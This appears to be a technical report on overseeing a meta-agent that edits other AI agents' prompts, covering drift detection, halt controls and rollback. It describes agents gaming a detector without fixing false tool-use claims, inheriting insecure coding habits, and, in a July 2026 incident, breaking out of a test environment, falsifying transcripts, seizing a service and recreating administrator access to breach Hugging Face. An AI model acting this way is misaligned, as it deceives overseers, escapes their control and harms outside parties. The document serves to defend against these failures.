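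In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used tools. The score depended on a detector that looked for certain markers. One version removed the markers, which defeated the detector without fixing the false claims. Because high-scoring versions are more likely to become parents, a trick like this can pass to many descendants before anybody notices it. Keeping the rules for choosing parents outside the agent's control didn't prevent the trick, because the agent could change the data those rules used.

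The example company could have the same problem if its service agents wrote their own summaries of conversations. A new prompt might lead agent 17 to record "question answered" when a customer had given up on reaching a person. The share of conversations settled without staff would rise, and the meta-agent would copy the prompt to other agents. The company should calculate the score from records that neither the meta-agent nor the service agents can write, such as the telephone system's list of transfers. Reliable records don't correct an incomplete objective, as Alzahrani's simulation showed.

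### What later versions inherit

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested how long agents keep a bad lesson after the tasks that taught it are gone. They used three self-modifying coding agents: Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the earlier Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). They first gave the agents misleading practice tasks that only code without a standard security check could pass. They then ran the evolved versions three times on each of ten ordinary tasks in which the check should have stayed on.

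In seven of eleven runs, the evolved agent left out the check in all 30 attempts, and in the other four it never did. Agents that had practised on honest versions of the tasks also never left it out. The Darwin Gödel Machine resisted the misleading tasks until the researchers changed one of its prompts, which had told it to look for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks.

Roesner and Kohno next took one affected version of each system and let it keep evolving on different practice tasks. The table shows how many of 30 attempts still left out the check.

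| Further practice | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same misleading tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Honest versions of those tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tasks, with one added for this check | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to remove this habit | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is close to the last column of the drift table, because the push has stopped. The habit hardly declined, which corresponds to a gain of about 1. The experiment couldn't have detected a higher gain, because almost every attempt was already insecure. So it shows that a bad lesson can persist through honest practice, but not that it grows.

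Even the specially designed tasks removed the cause in only one system, Hyperagents, which deleted the harmful instruction. SICA narrowed the instruction but kept it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a safe tool but kept the unsafe one. Designing such tasks also requires someone to know beforehand what the bad lesson is.

These results apply to managed agents better than the memory studies do. In SICA and Hyperagents, a meta-agent wrote the instruction for another component that did the programming, much as the company's meta-agent writes prompts for agent 17. SICA's three language-model reviewers did not block the instruction. In one run, the meta-agent flagged the instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a narrower version, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction did not change. When Roesner and Kohno added a security reviewer, it accepted the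 argument that the tests required the change and approved it. In the next round it objected, and the resulting agent wrote safe code.

Tools can pass on faults in the same way. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, agents made a tool for a harmless task and could then reuse it for a similar but more sensitive one. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, because either the tool was faulty or the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In Liu and colleagues' replication, the figure ranged from 24% to 56%.

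Inherited instructions can also make agents safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, during which they could edit the files that hold their standing instructions. The researchers then gave one of the edited files to four models and tried 30 attacks on each. The number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for the weakest model and from 1 to 0 for the strongest. Discussions of safety made up 34 of the network's 100 most popular posts, which probably explains why the models became safer. A network full of advice on pleasing users might have had the opposite effect.

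A meta-agent can also damage a prompt by losing good instructions. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) reports a case of what it calls context collapse on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use apps. A language model rewrote all of its accumulated notes at every step. As the notes grew long, the model compressed them into a much shorter, less informative summary, and performance dropped sharply.

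A single bad rewrite can cause a collapse without any feedback, but later versions start from the shortened text and can't recover what it left out. Suppose agent 17's prompt has 60 lines, including a rule that customers must not return damaged batteries by post. If the meta-agent condenses the prompt to 15 lines and drops that rule, the omission causes no problem until a customer posts a damaged battery. The meta-agent should therefore add, change or delete single lines instead of rewriting whole prompts, and the reviewer should see every deleted line.

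### Trusting a program that writes its successor

Roesner and Kohno's title refers to Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The lecture concerns compilers, the programs that translate the source code people write into a form that computers can run. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. The first inserts a secret way in when the compiler translates a login program. The second inserts both additions whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself. The owner can inspect the compiler's source code, find nothing wrong and recompile it, but the old compiler puts the additions back.

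David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. His method needs a second, independent compiler. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was its own translator, it works as follows:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler. The result has different bytes from the suspect program but should behave as the source code says.
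2. Use that result to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the second result with the suspect program, byte by byte.

If the suspect program has not been tampered with, the two are identical. If it contains Thompson's additions, they differ, unless the independent compiler contains the same ones. A match establishes that the program corresponds to its source code, but people still have to read the source code to judge whether it is harmless.

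The method assumes that the source code determines the program exactly, but a meta-agent's inputs don't exactly determine the prompt it writes. If it reads the same logs twice, it may write two differently worded prompts, both reasonable, so a difference in wording proves nothing. The company could instead compare behaviour by having a different model draft a new prompt for agent 17 from the reference configuration and the same evidence, then running both versions on the same claims.

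Agreement between two models would be weaker evidence than the matching bytes in Wheeler's method, because both models could learn the same mistake from the same source. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments with SICA, two models from different companies learned the same insecure behavior from the same tasks.

### When self-modification preserves goals

Thompson's problem starts with an attacker. A separate body of theory asks whether an agent that can change itself would choose to keep its goals. Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study idealised agents with a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to each possible course of events. In one of their models, each action has two parts,

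*a*ₜ = (*ǎ*ₜ, *π*ₜ₊₁),

where *ǎ*ₜ is what the agent does in the world and *π*ₜ₊₁ is the policy by which it will choose its next action. An agent that leaves itself alone picks *π*ₜ₊₁ = *π*ₜ. In a second model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function. For example, an agent that values correct refunds would decline to become one that values high ratings, because it foresees that its successor would pay unjustified claims, which is a bad outcome by its present standard. An agent that instead judged the future by whatever it would value then could choose a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy, and one that didn't foresee the effect could change its goals by accident. Hibbard had reached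 a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain by its present standard never replaces its utility function.

It is difficult to predict what a successor will do, and agents that rely on proof also face a logical obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, considers an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action is acceptable. Before it creates a successor that reasons in the same way, it needs to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Otherwise it would have to check every future decision itself, which would defeat the purpose of having a successor.

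Löb's theorem rules this out. Write □*P* for "the system can prove *P*". The theorem states that

if the system proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves *P*.

An agent that trusted all its own proofs in advance would accept □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*, including false ones such as 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1, so its proofs would be worthless. An agent can safely approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but that successor can approve only a still weaker one, so the agents lose reasoning power with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer only partial solutions.

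Language-model agents avoid the obstacle because they don't require proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark score instead, which doesn't guarantee that a change is beneficial.

The conditions for preserving goals fit language-model agents poorly too. The company's meta-agent has no utility function to consult before each proposal. Its behaviour depends on a trained model, a written objective and the logs it happens to read. It may predict that a higher ceiling will reduce handovers without predicting how customers will respond months later. The prompts of the agents it manages also mix goals with methods. If the meta-agent shortens agent 17's prompt and drops "check the photograph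 first", it makes speed matter more than accuracy without having decided to change the agent's goals.

The company can meet part of what the theory requires by having people choose the objective, keeping it where the meta-agent can't edit it, and judging every proposal by it. Each change then has to satisfy the present standard rather than one that the change itself would create. But this fixes only the standard for judging changes. The meta-agent would still learn from ratings that its own earlier changes had raised.

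## Noticing silent failure and undoing it

Forty agents can drift far from their approved behaviour without setting off an alarm. Suppose the company tests agent 17 every Friday and compares the result with the previous Friday's. If each week's edits make the agent slightly worse, the weekly decline is small enough to look like chance, and the worse result becomes the baseline for the following week.

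The refunds supervisor may also learn what the agents are doing mainly from the meta-agent's weekly summary. The meta-agent could accurately report that handovers to staff fell again but omit that more customers wrote twice about the same parcel. As with the evidence for a proposal, fixed code should select the summary's figures and draw its sample conversations at random.

### Two hundred test tasks over twelve weeks

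Comparing the agent with a fixed reference configuration can detect a gradual decline that the weekly comparison misses. Suppose the company keeps 200 test tasks with known correct outcomes and runs agent 17 on all of them every week. Under the reference configuration, the agent fails 1% of the tasks. The meta-agent's edits then raise the failure rate by a quarter of a percentage point a week, to 4% after 12 weeks.

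| Week | Expected failures | Above the week before | Above the average of the previous four weeks | Above the reference configuration | Chance of six or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | – | 0 | 2% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 21% |
| 8 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 4 | 56% |
| 12 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 6 | 81% |

The week-on-week comparison has to pick out half an extra failure, while chance alone typically changes the difference between two weeks by two to four failures. The gap from the reference configuration keeps growing. If an alarm sounds at six failures and *p* is the failure rate, then

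P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(200, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 0 to 5.

This gives the last column of the table. The alarm detects the final state about 81% of the time and has a false positive rate of about 2%. Because the test runs every week, the alarm has about a 74% chance of sounding at least once by week 6.

With 40 agents, the company would also get about two false alarms every three weeks. It could run the tasks a second time after each alarm and act only if the agent again fails at least six. That would reduce false alarms to about one every two years. The chance of catching the final state in any one week would fall to 66%, but the next week's test could still catch any drift that was missed.

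The calculation assumes that every task is equally likely to fail and that the results are independent. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and an agent may fail the same ones each week. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) therefore suggests repeated runs to establish how much behaviour normally varies. It also describes monitors whose baseline adapts to the system's recent behaviour, and cites a study in which such monitors detected four kinds of anomaly, including goal drift, faster than fixed thresholds did.

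That is a good reason to run an adaptive monitor as well, since it can adjust to a busy season and react quickly to a sudden jump. But a baseline that adjusts to the agent's recent behaviour also adjusts to slow drift. In the example, the four-week average is only 1.25 failures behind the current count, whether the drift has lasted four weeks or twelve. For high-risk systems under European law, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends comparing behaviour with the baseline from the system's original conformity assessment and setting thresholds that trigger a new assessment.

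The company should also rerun the reference configuration each week. If its failures rise too, the cause is probably outside the configuration, such as an update to the underlying model. People will need to replace the reference from time to time because refund policies change. But if they adopt the current configuration as the new reference every quarter, the reference will absorb three percentage points of drift each time. They should first test any new reference against the original.

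Failures can also be concentrated in one type of task, which an overall failure rate doesn't show. Suppose 20 of the 200 tasks involve a customer who asks for a person, and all six additional failures are among them. The overall rate is still 4%, but the agent now fails nearly a third of these customers. The company should also count failures by type of task.

### Hidden tests, planted changes and refused attempts

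The 200 tasks lose their value if the meta-agent can read them, because it could then write prompt lines that improve results on those tasks without improving the service agents' other work. The meta-agent needs to be kept out of the test folder, and test conversations need a separate log because it reads the service agents' usual logs. The company also shouldn't use the hidden tasks to decide which ordinary edits to accept, because the meta-agent could gradually learn from the decisions alone which edits score well.

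If agent 17's score on the visible acceptance test rises from 80% to 88% while its score on the hidden tasks stays the same, the edits have probably adapted it to that test.

A hidden test can still miss a particular kind of harm. To check for this, an engineer can take a copy of agent 17 that serves no customers and plant a bad change in it, such as a line that makes it tiresome to ask for a person. If the copy does as well on the 200 tasks as the original, the tasks don't detect that harm. The engineer can also use the same line as one of the planted proposals that test reviewers. If the reviewers catch all of the first ten planted proposals, their true catch rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

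The company can also count how often its write-time check refuses a change. If the check normally refuses two proposals a week, seven or more refusals in one week would happen by chance about once in four years. Such a rise may mean that the meta-agent's objective has started to lead it to propose changes that exceed a limit, or that somebody has changed the rules without telling it. A sudden absence of refusals is also worth investigating, because the meta-agent may have found a way to bypass the check.

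### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The incident shows how a company can miss a series of warnings. It is not a test of meta-agents, because none of the agents had authority to manage the others, and OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another.

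OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives this sequence:

| Date | What people or systems noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents' activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the evaluation |
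| 5 July | After a shared software service failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 6 July | The rebuilt service refused three attempts to reach the internet | Agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | OpenAI stopped the evaluations on 20 July and connected them to the break-in |

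OpenAI stopped the evaluations 55 days after the May observation and 23 days after the June alert. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but it later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signs could have led to an earlier response. It also reports that the leaders responsible for incidents did not know in early July about the message board or its significance. Staff had apparently treated each alert as a separate technical problem, much as the Friday test compares each week only with the one before.

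The three refused attempts on 6 July came about 35 hours before agents first reached the internet again. Three refusals in a large research system could easily have been routine, so the count alone might not have justified stopping. But they should have carried more weight after the previous day's discovery that agents had taken control of the service.

The records were not fully reliable. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found falsified records of tool use in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. Every case they found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its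 graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the transcripts OpenAI gave METR contained altered outputs.

The agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts. METR found no reasoning about deceiving people. An agent has a reason to alter any record that determines its score, so a tamper-evident log helps only if the entries are correct when they reach it.

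Agents can evidently direct one another without formal authority. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments, and nine agents in a random sample of 30 had at some point received work that originated with it.

METR's investigation had its own limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, and the team spent only six days on site. The team had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and the agents made errors that went undetected for some time. They also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One account of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the change was deceptive. A meta-agent that summarises its managed agents' logs could make the same mistake without trying to hide anything.

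### Who can halt the system

Since the incident, OpenAI has changed its most severe alerts so that they call staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software to stop an evaluation when nobody responds. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but this is its own judgement, made after it knew what to look for.

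On 27 June, staff had to find a reason to stop, so a default of pausing would probably have made a difference. In the example company, any supervisor on duty should be able to halt the meta-agent without asking permission. The worst immediate result of a mistaken halt is a delay to a few useful edits. Restarting should require both the security lead and the head of refunds, because it restores the meta-agent's authority. The meta-agent must not be able to edit the halt control, the alarm thresholds or the list of people who receive alerts.

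Halting the service agents is more disruptive than halting the meta-agent, because customers would have to wait for staff. The company could stop the meta-agent at once and let the 40 service agents keep answering questions, with their refund ceiling set to $0 and every claim passed to a person. But if the alarm concerns how the service agents treat customers, the company needs to stop them too.

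Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that automatic kill switches may not work well for agents, because somebody has to specify the triggering events in advance and an agent in a new situation may cause harm that nobody foresaw. This is a good argument against relying on automatic triggers alone. A supervisor can halt an agent for a reason that isn't on any list, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

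Gardhouse and colleagues also identify a gap in the European Union's AI Act. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can stop them safely, for example with a stop button, and must give deployers instructions for oversight. Deployers must assign competent people to oversight, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. A company that buys a meta-agent should therefore establish who can press the stop button at night, and test that it works.

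### The order of recovery

Once somebody has halted the meta-agent, the company should recover in this order:

1. **Freeze changes.** The configuration service rejects all edits to the 40 agents, and the agents stop writing to memory. An engineer copies the current state as evidence.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The security lead withdraws the credentials of the meta-agent, the affected service agents and any agents created on the meta-agent's proposal.
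3. **Restore the reference configuration.** An engineer loads it from a store that no agent can write to and issues new credentials.
4. **Trace what remains.** Staff look for memories, tools, data and sub-agents created since the reference configuration, then remove or re-approve each one.

If the engineer restored agent 17's prompt before freezing changes, the meta-agent could reapply its edit the same afternoon. If the old credentials remained valid, a temporary agent could keep acting on the old instructions after the prompt was restored.

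OpenAI's experience also shows why tracing matters. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI revoked credentials, rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses it knew about, but agents found another route within days. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. During the later clean-up, the company removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

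The stored configuration has to be kept where the agents can't change or delete it. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary backups could repair ordinary damage, but only protected storage survived an attack that also destroyed the backups. With protected storage, the researchers restored the agent after all eight attacks they tried. In one set of tests, however, every successful restoration also erased the one legitimate update they had made.

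The example company would lose more, because at three accepted edits a week, returning agent 17 to its configuration from 12 weeks ago would remove 36 edits, probably including useful ones. Staff can resubmit the useful ones one at a time, starting from the reference configuration. Returning to last week's version would keep more of the useful edits, but also most of the drift.

### What restoring a prompt leaves behind

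Suppose one of the 36 edits told agent 17 to offer a refund before the customer asks. An engineer restores the old prompt, and the sentence disappears from the file. Its effects may survive elsewhere:

| What remains | How it can still affect behaviour | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 17's note that quick refunds earn high ratings | Agent 17 reads it in later conversations | Set aside memories written since the edit |
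| Copies of the sentence in 22 other prompts | Those agents still offer early refunds | Restore or correct each prompt |
| A tool that lists customers "likely to want a refund" | Agents treat its list as a recommendation | Switch it off and test it again |
| Ratings and test cases collected after the edit | They favour the same edit when the meta-agent next proposes it | Exclude them from future evidence |
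| A temporary agent that analyses claims | It still has a copy of the instruction | Shut it down and check its output |

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) measured this effect in a small experiment. A language model started with a self-description that favoured careful answers. Tallam replaced that description with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the model build up memories of users who preferred speed. He then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model rated the answers to five difficult tasks, such as how to handle a suspicious payment.

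The rating for decisiveness was 2.0 under the original description, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that remained was therefore

*H* = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

Awareness of uncertainty recovered even less. It fell from 7.0 to 3.8 with the edit and memories. Restoring the description raised it only to 4.0, so about 94% of the decline remained.

The figure of 0.68 comes from five tasks and one family of models, so it isn't a reliable estimate for other agents. The retained memories also contained users' wishes, so the model may have been doing what it thought those users wanted. Still, the experiment shows that restoring an instruction doesn't necessarily restore behaviour. It involved an agent with an editable self-description, but a managed agent with its own memory could have the same problem, whoever edited its prompt.

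What staff can find depends on what the audit trail recorded. If each memory includes the version number of the configuration the agent was running when it wrote the memory, staff can find every note from the affected versions. Without that number, they may have to choose between deleting 12 weeks of memory and reading it all. Chen and colleagues add that a recovery report should state what people checked and what remains outside their control. In the example, staff might find all 22 copied prompts but be unable to trace a summary that somebody exported to a spreadsheet.

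After the clean-up, the company should run the 200 tasks again with the remaining memories and tools in place. A test of the restored prompt alone would pass even if agent 17's notes still encouraged refunds.

### When rollback can't undo the harm

Rollback returns software to an earlier state, but customers and bank accounts stay as they are. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore the state of agents. Some save the conversation and progress through a task, others save working files, and a few save an entire virtual computer. None of these restores the outside world. After a rollback, the agent therefore continues from a combination that may never have existed before:

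state after rollback = (saved parts, as they were) + (unsaved parts, as they are) + (outside world, as it is now).

Agent 17 might refund a $70 lamp just before an engineer restores the agent to its state from an hour earlier. The restored agent has no record of the refund, finds an open claim and pays again. Wu and colleagues demonstrated a double payment of this kind in an existing agent framework. The payment tool can prevent double payments by keeping its own list of refunded orders, which rollbacks don't change.

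Approvals can also be attached to the wrong version. In another of their examples, a coding agent removes malware from a project and records that the project passed a scan. If a rollback restores the infected files but keeps that record, the agent may release them as safe. The company should therefore tie each approval to the fingerprint of the configuration the supervisor saw.

An old configuration may contain permissions that somebody has since withdrawn. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that recovery can bring back revoked authority or repeat an irreversible action. Only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed offered any rollback mechanism, so there is little evidence on how well they work. In the example, the write-time check should compare a restored configuration with the current limits, as it would any other change.

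Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rollback requires a clearly defined safe state, which may not exist once an agent has taken consequential and irreversible actions. A reference configuration provides a safe state for the agents' settings, but restoring it doesn't undo what the agents have done. If each of the 40 agents paid ten unjustified $60 refunds a week for 12 weeks, the company would lose $288,000. Restoring every prompt would not recover that money, and it might not bring back customers who had given up trying to reach a person.

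The company can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If it held larger refunds until the next morning, an alarm in the afternoon could still stop that day's payments. This would help with a sudden failure, but after 12 weeks of drift it would stop only the last day's payments. A weekly budget for refunds by all 40 agents would limit the loss even if nobody noticed the drift. Once the budget ran out, the payment tool would send every further claim to staff, regardless of the agents' prompts.
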